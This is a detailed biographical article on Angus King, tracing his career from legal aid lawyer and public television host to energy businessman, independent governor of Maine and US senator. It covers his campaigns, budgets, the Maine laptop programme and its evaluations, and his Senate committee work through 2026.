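# Angus King: his career from Maine governor to independent US senator

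## Who is Angus King, and how did he become governor without a party?

Angus King (born 1944) is an American lawyer, former television host and energy businessman who was governor of Maine from January 1995 to January 2003 and has represented the state in the US Senate since January 2013. He won both offices as an independent. In the Senate he caucuses with the Democrats, which means he organises with them and gets his committee seats through them. As of December 2026 he is 82 and in his third term, which ends on January 3, 2031, according to the congressional biography on Voteview's *KING, Angus Stanley, Jr. (1944-)*. *About Senator King*, an early web page from the Office of Senator Angus King, calls him Maine's 71st governor, but 72nd is the better number because the state counts Janet Mills, the third governor after him, as its 75th.

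### Legal aid, the Senate and public television

King grew up in Alexandria, Virginia, and earned a degree in government from Dartmouth College in 1966 and a law degree from the University of Virginia in 1969. A national legal services programme then offered him a post in Louisiana, on a Sioux reservation in South Dakota, or in Maine. He chose Maine more or less by elimination, he recalled in *Interview with Angus King by Andrea L'Hommedieu* (2009), an oral history for Bowdoin College. He spent two and a half years in the small town of Skowhegan with Pine Tree Legal Assistance, which handled civil cases for people on low incomes. The founders of such programmes had expected big housing and civil rights cases, but King mostly handled divorces for people who had never been able to afford one, including thirteen in one day. He thought the service was important, but it did not improve his clients'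 prospects, and he wanted to work in politics.

In January 1972 King joined the campaign of William Hathaway, a Democratic congressman trying to unseat Maine's Republican senator, Margaret Chase Smith. King drove Hathaway around and took notes. Hathaway won that November and took his seat in January 1973. King was chief counsel to a Senate subcommittee from that month until the middle of 1975. The official biographies that list him in that job "in 1972" have the date wrong, since Hathaway was not yet a senator.

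The Senate biography and the National Governors Association's *Angus S. King* list King's subcommittee as Alcoholism and Narcotics, but he remembered it as Railroad Retirement. He may have served both in turn. His daily work was reading bills on labour, education and transport, writing memos on them and drafting amendments. On election night in 1974 he was in Hathaway's office, on the phone to Maine, when news came that James Longley, an independent, had beaten the Democrat George Mitchell for governor.

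King moved back to Maine in 1975 and opened a law practice in Brunswick, where he soon formed a small firm with two other young lawyers. According to CBS News' *Governor Angus King*, a profile from his time as governor, he began filling in as host of a weekly public television show to supplement his income. The substitute job became a regular one. He modelled his best-known programme, the public affairs show "MaineWatch", loosely on Jim Lehrer's national news hour, taking up a policy question and interviewing the politicians responsible for it.

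Published counts of his years as host range from eight to eighteen, mostly because they measure different things. The Portland Press Herald reported in April 1993 that his public television career had lasted 17 years and ended on March 17, 1993. This is the best-supported count, and it puts his start on Maine public television at about 1976. His last and longest-remembered show was "MaineWatch", where he had spent eight of those years, according to the Portland Press Herald of March 23, 1993. It followed a similar show called "Statewide" and a gap of about a year.

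The show made King's face and voice familiar to politically attentive people across Maine, but it did not make him a household name. When he started campaigning, he admitted to the editors of the Bangor Daily News that "Joe Sixpack" often ignored his kind of television. He had also not revealed his opinions on the show. In December 1993, the paper's *Angus King brings his ideas to Maine voters* described a moderator whose views had been impossible to read and who now had to spend his days announcing them.

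### Selling saved electricity

King left the law in 1983 to become vice president and general counsel of Swift River/Hafslund, a company that developed hydroelectric and biomass power projects in New England. New owners later bought the company and laid off staff, including King. According to Maine: An Encyclopedia, he gave up part of his severance pay for the rights to a conservation project he had been working on there. In 1989 he used the project to start his own company, Northeast Energy Management, with a stake of $50,000, according to CBS News.

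King's company won a contract to supply energy savings to Central Maine Power, the state's largest utility. It replaced large electricity users' lighting, blowers and other equipment with more efficient models, and charged the utility for the reduction. The savings were worth money to the utility because, if a shipyard or a paper mill used less electricity, it could sell that power to other customers instead of generating more or buying it elsewhere to meet growing demand.

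The utility paid King's company for each kilowatt-hour saved, at roughly a third to a half of what it would have cost to buy that power. The company kept what was left after paying for the equipment, and the mill or school had a smaller bill. Gordon Weil, an energy consultant and former public advocate, accepted the idea and thought King had done nothing wrong, but he believed King had received too much compared with ordinary ratepayers.

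Early in 1994, a Massachusetts utility holding company bought Northeast Energy Management for $19.8 million, a large sum for a firm with two employees. King told the Portland Press Herald that July that he had kept $8 million after bank loans, capital gains taxes and other costs. The timing of the sale helped him, because he was by then eight months into a campaign for governor with no party to pay for it.

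### Leaving the Democrats

King had been a Democrat all his adult life. In February 1993, while still moderating his programme, he let slip that he might run for governor. Greg Gadberry, a Press Herald columnist, criticised him for staying on as moderator for another month and a half. By May King had left both the programme and the party. He said he left the party because the Democrats had become "too much the party that is looking for something from government" (Bangor Daily News, *Candidate King maps course to Augusta*, 1993). At the meeting where he said this, he used charts on state spending, lost manufacturing jobs, taxes and the cost of workers' compensation to argue that Maine was driving away the businesses on which everything else depended.

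King estimated that about 25 per cent of Maine voters would start out open to a candidate like him, based on the results of earlier independents, including Longley in 1974 and Ross Perot in the 1992 presidential race. He assumed he would need 40 per cent to win.

In October 1994, Susan Collins, the Republican nominee for governor and later King's colleague in the Senate, told a reporter that King had become an independent only because he did not think he could beat Joseph Brennan, a former two-term governor, in the Democratic primary. Some evidence supports her claim. King had considered running for Congress in 1986 but dropped the idea when Brennan entered the race, and Brennan won the 1994 primary with 56 per cent of the vote in a field of five.

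King himself dated his first doubts to 1975, when as Hathaway's aide he studied a summer camp safety bill that specified even the number of latrines per camper. He told CBS News that years of interviewing politicians had persuaded him that both parties held too tightly to their lines. Angus for Maine, his campaign organisation, gives the economy and excessive partisanship as his reasons for running. King had an interest in how these recollections sounded, and he left the party only a few weeks before he declared, which supports Collins's account, though Brennan had not yet announced his own candidacy. King was also open about the tactical side. The Bangor Daily News reported in 1993 that he had left for both moral and political reasons, and both probably played a part.

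### The 1994 campaign

An independent candidate skips the primary and qualifies for the November ballot by collecting signatures, so party activists can't reject him. But he also has no bloc of loyal party voters and gets none of the publicity that comes with winning a nomination. King's campaign was largely an attempt to buy that publicity. The political scientist Christian Potholm described the strategy in Moen and Potholm's *Year of change* (1994), a review of that year's elections. King advertised on television during the primary season, before anyone could vote for him. After Brennan and Collins won their nominations in June and rose in the polls, he spent heavily on a second round of advertising over the summer. He wanted to be in second place when the early September polls appeared, so that voters would see the race as a choice between him and Brennan.

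King paid for about three-fifths of his campaign for governor himself. He put in $1 million of the $1.6 million total, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Maine's King stands alone in nation* (1994). Maine: An Encyclopedia lists $700,000 in contributions on top of his $1 million.

Analysts quoted in the Portland Press Herald of June 16, 1994 thought the primaries had hurt King, because both parties had chosen centrists and left him little room between them. But Collins had come out of an eight-way primary with little money, and conservatives in her own party immediately attacked her over abortion and gay rights. A legal dispute over whether she met the residency requirement occupied her for most of the summer. In early September, a Press Herald poll put her at 11 per cent. Moen and Potholm call the poll misleading, since it left out the candidates' party labels and so favoured the better-known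 Brennan; they put her real support at about double that. King still used the poll, sending out a letter that called the race a two-man affair. Collins, who received a copy, wrote back that she was astonished he would tell Republicans to abandon her, the Portland Press Herald reported in September 1994.

It was clearer whom King opposed than what he supported. He called himself a fiscal conservative and social moderate, and he published a 132-page book of proposals. The Portland Press Herald (1994) reported that these included cutting the state workforce by a fifth over four years and ending state money for the University of Maine's law school, but that most Mainers knew little of his views on specific issues. His plan to replace a tax on business machinery with a higher corporate income tax hurt him when his opponents presented it as a $100 million tax increase. Moen and Potholm liken his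 candidacy to a Rorschach test, in which people saw whatever they wished.

Collins accused King of dodging the issues of gun control, abortion, gay rights and taxes, while Brennan criticized his environmental record, the Portland Press Herald reported on September 11, 1994. The Democratic Party's chairwoman also asked whether King's wife, a lobbyist for Central Maine Power, had played any part in his contract with the company. King had won the contract in competitive bidding, and nothing more seems to have come of the question. In October 1994, Collins ran the first paid advertisement of the race to name an opponent, challenging King's claim to be a conservative businessman and an independent, according to the Portland Press Herald. King often attacked Brennan from the right for raising taxes and refusing to say how he would cut spending, according to the Bangor Daily News' *How Angus King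 went from a Democratic Party exile to a darling* (2017).

### Winning with a third of the vote

The official count, in the Maine Department of the Secretary of State's *General Election Tabulation* (1994), was close:

| Candidate | Label | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angus King | Independent for Maine | 180,829 | 35.37% |
| Joseph Brennan | Democrat | 172,951 | 33.83% |
| Susan Collins | Republican | 117,990 | 23.08% |
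| Jonathan Carter | Independent Maine Greens | 32,695 | 6.39% |
| Write-ins | | 6,843 | 1.34% |

King won by 7,878 votes. His label, "Independent for Maine", did not represent a party. Carter's label also included the word "Independent", but he was running to establish the Green Party, and his share of the vote passed the 5 per cent that Maine required for official recognition.

The Bangor Daily News reported that well-off Republicans along the coast north of Portland had deserted Collins, and town figures show that King outpolled her by more than two to one in Falmouth, Cumberland, Yarmouth and Freeport. King also carried the Democratic stronghold of Lewiston by 99 votes. Brennan won Portland by a much wider margin and Saco, another Democratic stronghold, by about 700 votes, although the newspaper credited Saco to King. Collins led in five northern and eastern counties, where King often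 ran third.

Maine elected its governor by plurality, so the candidate with the most votes won, with no minimum share and no run-off. King was almost 75,000 votes short of the 255,655 needed for a majority. He was also well below the 40 per cent he had thought he needed, but Collins and Carter together took nearly 30 per cent, so a smaller share was enough to win. This was not unusual in Maine, where several candidates often split the vote. John Baldacci, a Democrat, won the next two elections after King's with 47.2 and then 38.1 per cent, according to the results in the Sun Journal's *2022 Governor's Race*.

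The result of a run-off between King and Brennan would have depended on the 150,000 people who had voted for Collins or Carter. King was popular with Republicans, which suggests that many of Collins's supporters would have preferred him to Brennan. But according to exit polls cited by Moen and Potholm, sizeable numbers of Democratic women in Maine's northern congressional district had switched from Brennan to Collins in the last days. Brennan's own campaign had helped cause the switch by publicising a poll that showed Collins level with King, hoping she would take votes from him. Some of those women might have gone back to Brennan in a run-off.

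## What did he do as governor, and in the decade after?

King took office in January 1995 with a Republican Senate, a Democratic House and no party colleague in either. "I have 186 skeptics," he said of the legislators in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Maine's King Makes Independence a Virtue* (1999). His timing was good because his Republican predecessor, John McKernan, and the Democratic leaders had stopped speaking during a budget fight that shut down the state government. Libby Mitchell, a Democrat who was speaker of the House from 1996 to 1998, recalled that King owed neither party anything but needed votes from both, so all three sides had to negotiate. He could also appoint whom he liked, since he had no party workers to reward.

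King's main tool was the veto. In the late 1990s the stock market boom brought in far more capital gains tax than the state had forecast, and by 2000 the surplus was about $300 million. Republicans wanted to spend it on tax cuts and Democrats on programmes. Grant Pennoyer, who directed the legislature's fiscal office, remembered that King set a limit instead of taking a side. He would veto any budget that left a "structural gap" of more than $300 million, meaning that the cost of existing laws and programmes would exceed expected revenue by that much in the following two-year budget. The legislature spent nearly all the surplus, but the projected gap stayed within King's limit, at about $256 million.

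This approach sometimes failed. Some Republicans would not settle, and the Democrats twice passed the budget alone, according to the Bangor Daily News' *The end of the King era* (2003).

### Taxes, prisons and schools

King eliminated more than 1,000 state jobs and approved tax cuts worth about $140 million a year. Debra Plowman, a former Republican legislator, told the Bangor Daily News that he had still broken his promise to shrink the government, since the state budget had grown by nearly $3 billion in eight years. Pat LaMarche, a Green who ran against him in 1998, complained that he looked after business and raised taxes on petrol, cigarettes and takeaway meals, which take a larger share of poor people's income. King also vetoed a 25-cent rise in the minimum wage. The two complaints are compatible because, for most of his time in office, the economic boom paid for both a bigger budget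 and lower income and business taxes.

King was proudest of his work on prisons, which he had not made a priority in his 1994 campaign book. His administration demolished and rebuilt the Maine State Prison and built two new juvenile facilities. In 1994 about 15 per cent of the young offenders at the Maine Youth Center attended school for five hours a day, and King said that by the end of his second term all did.

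Maine Magazine's *Angus King, Jr* also credits him with significant reforms in education, land conservation and mental health services. In 1997, the state adopted the Learning Results, its first common standards for what pupils should know. King also signed a law requiring fingerprints and background checks for all school employees. In 1999, voters approved a $50 million bond to buy land for conservation. His mental health record is harder to judge because a 1990 court settlement over the state's psychiatric hospital in Augusta bound the state throughout his two terms.

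### Re-election in 1998

In January 1998 an ice storm cut off electricity across most of Maine for up to two weeks. King visited shelters and repair crews, spoke on the radio every day and asked people to check on their neighbours. His approval rating before that year's election was about 75 per cent.

He won in November with 58.61 per cent of the vote. James Longley Jr., the Republican and the son of Maine's first independent governor, received 18.93 per cent, the Democrat Thomas Connolly 12.00 per cent and LaMarche 6.82 per cent. King carried all 16 counties and, unlike four years earlier, did not need his opponents to split the vote. He was the first candidate for governor to win a majority since 1982.

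He did worst in the north and east, winning less than 45 per cent of the vote in Washington County. Those regions had lost thousands of manufacturing jobs, and many people there thought he cared mainly about the prosperous south. King called this "a bad rap" and said that natural-resource industries had been declining worldwide for a century. Academics complained that he was using tax breaks to attract call centres while neglecting the state university system. In 1999, about three months before King announced his best-known policy, Sandy Maisel, a professor of government at Colby College, told Pew Charitable Trusts that King's charisma would be his legacy because his record left others little to build on.

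### Getting the laptop plan through

King traced the Maine Learning Technology Initiative to a conversation with Seymour Papert, a founder of the MIT Media Lab. Papert told him that putting a few more computers in schools would achieve little, and that teaching would change only when every student had one. In March 2000 King proposed a $65 million endowment, with $50 million from the state's surplus and $15 million from elsewhere. Starting in 2002, the interest would buy each of Maine's roughly 16,000 new seventh-graders a laptop to keep every year. King argued that if the state did nothing, wealthy districts would buy laptops first and poor ones would fall behind (Zehr, 2000, *Plan To Give Laptops To Maine 7th Graders Faces Doubtful Future*).

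Legislators objected to the plan because the state had identified 80 school renovation projects and could pay for only 25, so senators were hearing from constituents about leaking roofs. Philip Harriman, the senior Republican on the appropriations committee, thought it "highly unlikely" that the plan would pass.

The legislature set aside the money that spring but gave the question of how to use it to a task force of legislators, educators and technology experts, which included Harriman. The Bangor Daily News' *Battered laptop plan still online* describes how much the task force changed:

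- Schools would own the laptops and lend them out like library books, because people disliked the idea of a giveaway.
- The programme would start with seventh and eighth grades and reach high schools only if money allowed.
- Some of the money would train teachers, which King had not proposed.
- Students would use the computers to learn other subjects, whereas King had stressed learning to use computers.

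King also gave legislators ways to see the idea working. A middle school in Guilford was already trying it with money from a local textile firm, and the education department set up computers in the State Office Building. He found allies in both parties on the education committee. In 2001 the legislature cut the endowment from $50 million to $30 million but let the programme go ahead. King had given up student ownership and four of the six grades, but he had kept Papert's principle of one computer for each student.

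After the economy weakened, Mary Cathcart, a Democratic state senator and early supporter of the laptop plan, said she would now rather spend the money on sending people to college. She still expected a compromise because King could use his veto, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Budget Squeeze Threatens Maine Laptop Plan* (2001). By February 2002 the state faced a projected $250 million shortfall, and House leaders of both parties were considering cuts to the laptop fund, according to Hoff's *Maine Laptop Push Advances, But Eyed for Cuts* (2002). Joseph Bruno, the House Republican leader, said that if he had to choose between laptops and nursing homes, he would cut the laptops first. King offered to take $5 million out of the fund, and the budget he signed in March kept the remaining $25 million, according to MacTech's *Maine middle school iBook budget remains intact* (2002).

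By then the state also had a four-year, $37.2 million contract with Apple, awarded that winter, for computers, wireless networks, training and support. That comes to about $250 a year for each machine. More than 17,000 seventh-graders and their teachers received laptops in the autumn of 2002, and the eighth grade followed a year later. By 2004 nearly 34,000 students and 3,000 teachers in 240 schools had laptops, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Maine Laptop Program Bugged by Budget Concerns* (2004).

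In the autumn of 2002, while schools were still handing out the first laptops, the state began drawing on the endowment to cover budget shortfalls, and by 2004 it was empty. The programme then depended on the legislature's support, and that year legislators declined to extend it to ninth grade. High schools could join from 2009, after the state negotiated a lower price with Apple, according to the Maine Department of Education's *MLTI History*.

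### Did the laptops help students learn?

The state's education commissioner hired researchers at the University of Southern Maine to evaluate the laptop programme. Maine gave laptops to every middle school within about a year, so the researchers could not use the simplest method, comparing schools that had laptops with schools that did not, and had to work around this.

The first statewide results were disappointing, with eighth-graders' 2004 scores in reading, writing, maths and science essentially the same as in the previous two years. Silvernail (2005), in *Does Maine's Middle School Laptop Program Improve Learning*, gave three reasons why the tests might have missed a benefit. Districts used the laptops in very different ways, and some did not let students take them home. The state tested a different group of eighth-graders each year, so it could not follow anyone's progress. The tests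 also rewarded recall more than skills such as finding and analysing information. These are fair reasons not to call the programme either a failure or a success. Silvernail nevertheless concluded that students were learning "more, better, and quicker", based mostly on what teachers and parents believed.

The main claim of a statewide gain is about writing. In *A Middle School One-to-One Laptop Program*, Silvernail, Pinkham and colleagues (2011) compared the writing scores of all eighth-graders in 2000 and 2005, more than 16,000 students each time. The average rose from 534.1 to 537.6 on a scale of 500 to 580, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). They attributed the rise partly to the laptops, since no other new writing programme had reached every school.

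The timing makes this doubtful. The average for 2004 was about 536.9, according to figures in Silvernail's 2005 brief, so most of the rise had happened by then. If scores in 2004 were also level with those in 2002, as Silvernail accepts in the brief, much of the improvement probably came before the laptops.

Students who wrote both their drafts and their final copies on the laptop averaged 538.8 in 2005, compared with 532.0 for those who did not use it for writing. But the second group had only 642 students, who may already have been weaker or less interested writers. *Maine's Laptop Program is Improving Student Writing*, a critique from the Maine Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that only about half of the students surveyed for the original writing study thought their work had improved.

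The maths study had the strongest design. The researchers randomly assigned 56 schools to two groups and gave teachers in one group two years of training in maths and in teaching it with technology. Their students' average score rose from 32.1 to 54.6 per cent, while the other group's rose from 27.8 to 47.9 per cent. The first group's lead grew from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the starting gap. Because students in both groups had laptops, the trial is evidence for training teachers but cannot show the effect of the laptops alone.

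A study compared two science classes taught by the same teacher. Students who made narrated animations about the tilt of the Earth's axis scored 87 per cent a month later, against 63 per cent for those who drew paper diagrams. The difference is large, but two classes are too few to show much about a whole state.

Silvernail and colleagues surveyed about 1,690 teachers in 2010, and 80 per cent said students were more engaged when using the laptops. The state was then spending $10.5 million a year on the programme, or $308 per laptop. Districts added an average of $283 per laptop, though only 28 of 155 returned usable figures. The total of $591 was about 5 per cent of what Maine spent on each student.

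National test scores do little to settle whether the laptops helped Maine's students learn. The share of the state's eighth-graders who were proficient in maths rose from 30 per cent in 2000 to 39 per cent in 2011, but scores were rising across the country. In reading, the share went from 38 per cent in 2002 to 39 per cent in 2011, according to the Bangor Daily News' *King's laptops leveled playing field, but academic benefits hard to assess* (2012). Texas, unlike Maine, had a comparison group. It compared 22 middle schools that received laptops with 22 that did not, and the results were mixed, according to The Maine Monitor's *King's laptops leveled playing field, but academic benefits hard to assess*.

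WGBH's *Do Laptops Help Learning* (2017) reported that Maine still had no measurable gain in statewide test scores from the programme, which cost about $12 million a year, and that Governor Paul LePage, a Republican, had called it a "massive failure". His judgment goes further than the evidence, which cannot rule out a modest benefit. King said in 2012 that he had never promised higher test scores and had wanted to connect students to the world. He succeeded in providing access, since every seventh- and eighth-grader got the same laptop. But Amy Johnson, an education researcher at the University of Southern Maine, told WGBH that while larger schools with more money had found creative uses for the laptops, many students in poor and rural schools were still using only word processing and slides. King had also promoted the plan as a way to give Maine an economic edge, but none of these studies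 followed the students into work.

### The budget he left behind

The Democrat John Baldacci succeeded King in January 2003 and had to close what he called a "billion-dollar revenue gap" (*Budget Address of Governor John Elias Baldacci*, 2003). When King ran for the Senate in 2012, Republicans used the same figure against him, comparing it with the surplus of 2000.

Jack Nicholas, who had been King's budget officer, replied in the Portland Press Herald that King had left no deficit, because Maine's constitution forbids one. The figure was a structural gap, a forecast shortfall for the next two years. The governor's budget bureau put it at $787 million and the legislature's fiscal office at $958 million, and a poor revenue forecast then added about $50 million. Some accounts give $1.2 billion, which the Sun Journal considered too high. Nicholas pointed out that King had inherited a gap of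 between $150 million and $300 million. King had built up the state's reserve fund from $6.4 million to a peak of $143.7 million, and still left $29.4 million in it after the downturn.

Nicholas is right about the terms, but Baldacci still had to close the gap, which was at least two and a half times as large as the one King had inherited. Nicholas blamed the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the fall in the stock market that followed. These explain much of the gap, but the state had already projected a gap of $256 million before the attacks. Maine had used a temporary boom in capital gains to pay for lasting commitments. Both parties in the legislature had wanted this, and King had limited the practice but not stopped it.

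### Teaching and wind power

After leaving office, King spent six months touring the country with his family in a motor home. He became a visiting lecturer at Bowdoin College in 2004 and a lecturer at Bates College in 2009, teaching American politics and political leadership at both.

He also went back to the energy business. In 2007 he founded Independence Wind with Rob Gardiner, who had worked for Maine's public broadcasting network. Their main project, with Wagner Forest Management as a partner, was a 22-turbine wind farm on a ridge in Roxbury, in western Maine, projected to cost $120 million. The state's environmental regulator approved the plan in August 2009. King thought a contribution of 10 or 20 per cent from wind would be very significant, though he did not claim that wind could replace other sources of electricity.

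In 2011 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $102 million loan for the project, so taxpayers would bear most of the loss if it failed. Republicans attacked the guarantee the next year, arguing that the turbines were ordinary commercial equipment and did not need the help. The department justified its support by citing a control system that let the turbines run in a wider range of winds. King sold his share of the company after entering the Senate race in March 2012, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

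## How does an independent work in the Senate, and what has King done there?

Olympia Snowe, a popular Republican senator and the favourite to win a fourth term, announced on February 28, 2012 that she would retire, blaming political polarisation. Chellie Pingree, a Democratic congresswoman, began preparing to run for the seat, but decided to stay in the House after King entered the race about a week later. Some Republicans alleged that he had made a deal with the Democrats to keep her out, which he called "hogwash". Her decision meant he did not face a well-known Democratic opponent, as he had in 1994.

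During the campaign, King would not say which party he would caucus with. He campaigned against the influence of money, and in June he offered to discourage outside groups from spending on his behalf if his opponents did the same. A month later he attended a Washington fundraiser that took in some money from political action committees. Republicans called this "the height of hypocrisy". King said he took no joy in it but needed the money to defend himself.

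He won in November with 52.89 per cent of the vote, against 30.75 per cent for the Republican, Charlie Summers, and 13.26 per cent for the Democrat, Cynthia Dill. He carried all 16 counties. Unlike in 1994, he won a majority, largely because Democratic voters chose him over their own nominee. Barack Obama won about 56 per cent in Maine on the same day, so most Obama voters must have passed over Dill.

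By 2018 Maine had adopted ranked-choice voting for Senate elections, so a candidate with less than half of the first choices needed transferred votes to win. King has won a first-round majority both times he has run under this system, so it has never decided one of his elections. In 2018 he won 54.31 per cent, ahead of the Republican Eric Brakey with 35.23 per cent and the Democrat Zak Ringelstein with 10.45 per cent. He lost two counties to Brakey, including Somerset, where he had started out as a legal aid lawyer. In 2024 he won about 52 per cent against the Republican Demi Kouzounas, the Democrat David Costello and another independent, Jason Cherry.

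### Why he sits with the Democrats

A senator's influence depends heavily on committees, which write most bills and question the officials who carry them out. At the start of each two-year Congress, the party leaders agree on how many seats each side gets on every committee, roughly in proportion to its numbers in the Senate. Each caucus then chooses who fills its seats, and the full Senate approves the lists. The majority has more seats and supplies the chairs, who largely control what their committees consider.

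The party caucuses fill Senate committee seats, so a senator who belongs to neither can vote and speak on the floor but has to hope that one side gives up a committee seat for him. After the 2012 election, King met with both leaders, the Democrat Harry Reid and the Republican Mitch McConnell, and the following week he chose to caucus with the Democrats. He said it made more sense to join the side with a clear majority, and that he would have been largely shut out of committee work without a caucus. His decision gave the Democrats' side 55 seats, including his own and that of the other independent, Bernie Sanders of Vermont.

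King began with seats on the Armed Services, Intelligence, Budget, and Rules and Administration committees. The Bangor Daily News (2012) wrote in an editorial that the Rules seat suited his promise to "move the Senate toward functionality", because that committee handles filibuster and campaign finance rules.

King had not ruled out joining the Republicans if they won the Senate in 2014. When they did, he stayed in the Democratic caucus, even though it lost its committee chairs and some of its seats (Bangor Daily News, 2014). He said that it was good for a state to have one senator in each party's caucus and important to have one in the president's party. "It does not mean I have become a Democrat," he added.

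Those arguments explain his choice in 2014 better than they explain what he did later. When Donald Trump became president in January 2017 with a Republican Senate, the only one of King's stated reasons that still applied was balance with Collins, his Republican colleague. King stayed with the Democrats anyway, probably because he agreed with them more often. After the 2020 election the Senate was split 50–50, with King and Sanders counted on the Democratic side, so the Republicans would have had a majority if either had switched.

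### Armed Services and the Golden Dome

The Armed Services Committee oversees the military and drafts the National Defense Authorization Act. It matters to Maine because of two large employers: Bath Iron Works, which builds warships, and Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which maintains and repairs Navy vessels. King has served on the committee's Seapower subcommittee since 2013. In November 2026 he told Hung Cao, the nominee for Navy secretary, that the administration's budget was "not supportive" of its own promise to rebuild shipbuilding, according to *Press Releases* from King's office.

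His main post on the committee has been on the Strategic Forces subcommittee. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists the subcommittee's responsibilities as nuclear forces, arms control, space programmes, missile defence and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. King became the subcommittee's chair in 2021. After Republicans won back the Senate, the ranking member, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, took the chair for the Congress that began in January 2025, and King became ranking member. Fischer's office announced her appointment in *Fischer Announces Appointment to Key Senate Armed Services Subcommittees*. King's office still describes him as chair on its outdated *Committee Assignments* page.

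The subcommittee's biggest dispute in 2026 was over the Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for layers of defences on the ground and in space to stop missiles aimed at the United States. At an April hearing, Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defence, told senators that the existing system had a single ground-based layer, designed to stop a small attack from North Korea, and that the country had no defence against hypersonic or advanced cruise missiles. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, said that the basic technology already existed and that the greatest challenge was organisational (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

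When Trump chose a design for the shield in May 2025, its price was $175 billion, according to an Associated Press report cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office. A year later, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it could cost as much as $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures may cover different systems or periods, but accounting differences are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

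On September 29, 2026, King questioned outside scholars at a hearing about what Golden Dome would cost taxpayers. His office said he had wanted more concrete information in an open hearing because the programme's details were still vague. Eight days later, Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* that the plan still lacked the support it needed in Congress.

In November the Republican-led Appropriations Committee cut deeply into Trump's $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a draft spending bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee warned that the project depended too much on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a majority pass budget measures without the 60 votes that most bills need. King doesn't sit on Appropriations and had no direct part in the cut. As ranking member he could press witnesses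 and publicise their answers, but the majority controlled the subcommittee and Appropriations decided the funding.

Two Republican chairs of the Armed Services Committee praised King's diligence. John McCain called him "one of the most serious and hard-working members" of the committee, and Jim Inhofe said he always stayed to the end of hearings. Both quotations come from *Senator King to Chair Subcommittee on National Parks for 117th Congress* (2021), from King's office, which had good reason to choose flattering ones, though neither man was obliged to praise him.

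### Intelligence and the Russia inquiry

The Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the country's spy agencies and checks that their programmes obey the law. It does most of its work in closed session, so outsiders can see little of what any one member contributes.

The exception was its inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The committee, under Republican chairs, published its findings in five volumes in 2019 and 2020. It concluded that Russian military intelligence had hacked and leaked Democrats' emails, that Russian operatives had spread propaganda on social media, and that Russia had probed state election systems.

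King was one of the more outspoken members of the inquiry. He said that the whole committee had "no doubt whatsoever" about the Kremlin's responsibility, and he called the cyberattacks "a frontal assault on our democracy". The committee's agreement was significant because Trump had repeatedly cast doubt on Russia's role, which could have split the members along party lines. The inquiry was a joint effort, so King's contribution is hard to separate from his colleagues'. It also added to his interest in cybersecurity, which later led him to co-chair the Cyberspace Solarium Commission.

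### Parks, power lines and veterans

King asked for a seat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee in 2014 because he considered high energy prices one of Maine's most serious problems. The committee covers energy policy, electricity markets, pipelines, national parks and other federal land. He told the Bangor Daily News that New England needed more natural gas pipelines in the short term and renewable energy in the long term. He agreed with Governor LePage about the pipelines, though LePage was a fierce critic of King's wind business.

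King became chair of the National Parks subcommittee in 2021, and the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Subcommittee on Energy* page now lists him as its ranking member. His main achievement on parks came in 2020, when he was a lead co-sponsor of the Great American Outdoors Act, which set aside money for overdue repairs in national parks and permanently funded a federal programme that buys and protects land. His office credits him with leading the parks bill that became part of the act, although several senators from both parties sponsored it.

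King was more cautious about new federal land in Maine. He had "serious reservations" about proposals for the Katahdin Woods and Waters National Monument in the north of the state, but he supported it when Obama created it in 2016, saying the administration's commitments had convinced him. He expected the monument to help diversify the local economy without hurting the paper industry.

King's work on energy prices and his support for renewable power both involve transmission lines. Wind and solar farms are often far from the cities that need their electricity, and a new line can wait years for permits. On November 19, 2026, the Senate voted 62–33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which aims to speed up permitting. King welcomed it as a way to lower household bills and bring more renewable power to homes.

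King also opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline from Canada because of its effect on the climate. He was frustrated by how long Obama took to decide on it, but he thought Congress should not pass laws approving or rejecting individual construction projects.

King joined the Veterans' Affairs Committee in February 2023 and listed suicide prevention and an easier return to civilian life as priorities, according to *Senator King Appointed to Senate Veterans’ Affairs Committee* (2023), from his office. In November 2026 he introduced a bill to give veterans of the war with Iran the same benefits for illnesses caused by toxic exposure as veterans of other conflicts.

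### How independent is he?

King has called himself "neither a Democrat nor a Republican, but an American". Published scores seem to differ on whether his record fits that description, mainly because they measure different things.

National Journal magazine scored King 59 per cent liberal and 41 per cent conservative, based on roll-call votes from 2013. The scores compared senators with one another, so his put him to the left of the Republicans but to the right of most of his own caucus. FiveThirtyEight, a data journalism site, found that by January 2021 King had sided with Trump on about 38 per cent of the first-term votes on which Trump had taken a position. That probably overstates their agreement, since the count included nominations and spending bills that many Democrats supported.

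The Conservative Political Action Conference scores senators on votes it selects as tests of conservatism. King's lifetime rating in 2025 was 6.83 per cent. These votes exclude most of the routine business on which the parties agree, so the ratings make almost every senator look more partisan.

Two other measures put him much closer to the middle. The Lugar Center, a think tank, looks at how often senators sponsor bills with members of the other party, and in 2023 it placed King in the top fifth for bipartisanship. GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, also uses patterns of sponsorship and ranks him near the Senate's ideological centre. (A widely repeated figure that he votes with the Democrats just 43 per cent of the time comes without a clear period and is hard to square with the rest.)

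The scores suggest that King often writes bills with Republicans but usually votes with Democrats when the parties are opposed. He made a similar point in 2014: "who I caucus with is less important than who I work with."

King endorsed senators from both parties that year. He backed Collins for re-election, calling her a "model Senator", and supported Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat. In supporting Collins, he broke with the Democrats, who had their own candidate against her.

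He has also voted against the left of his caucus. In March 2019 he voted against the Green New Deal, a sweeping plan for climate and jobs, although he considers climate change one of the most serious threats to the country. The vote is a limited guide to senators' views, because McConnell had called it to embarrass the Democrats. Most of them voted "present" in protest, and only three joined King in voting no. In 2021 he opposed Sanders's attempt to add a $15 minimum wage to a pandemic relief bill.

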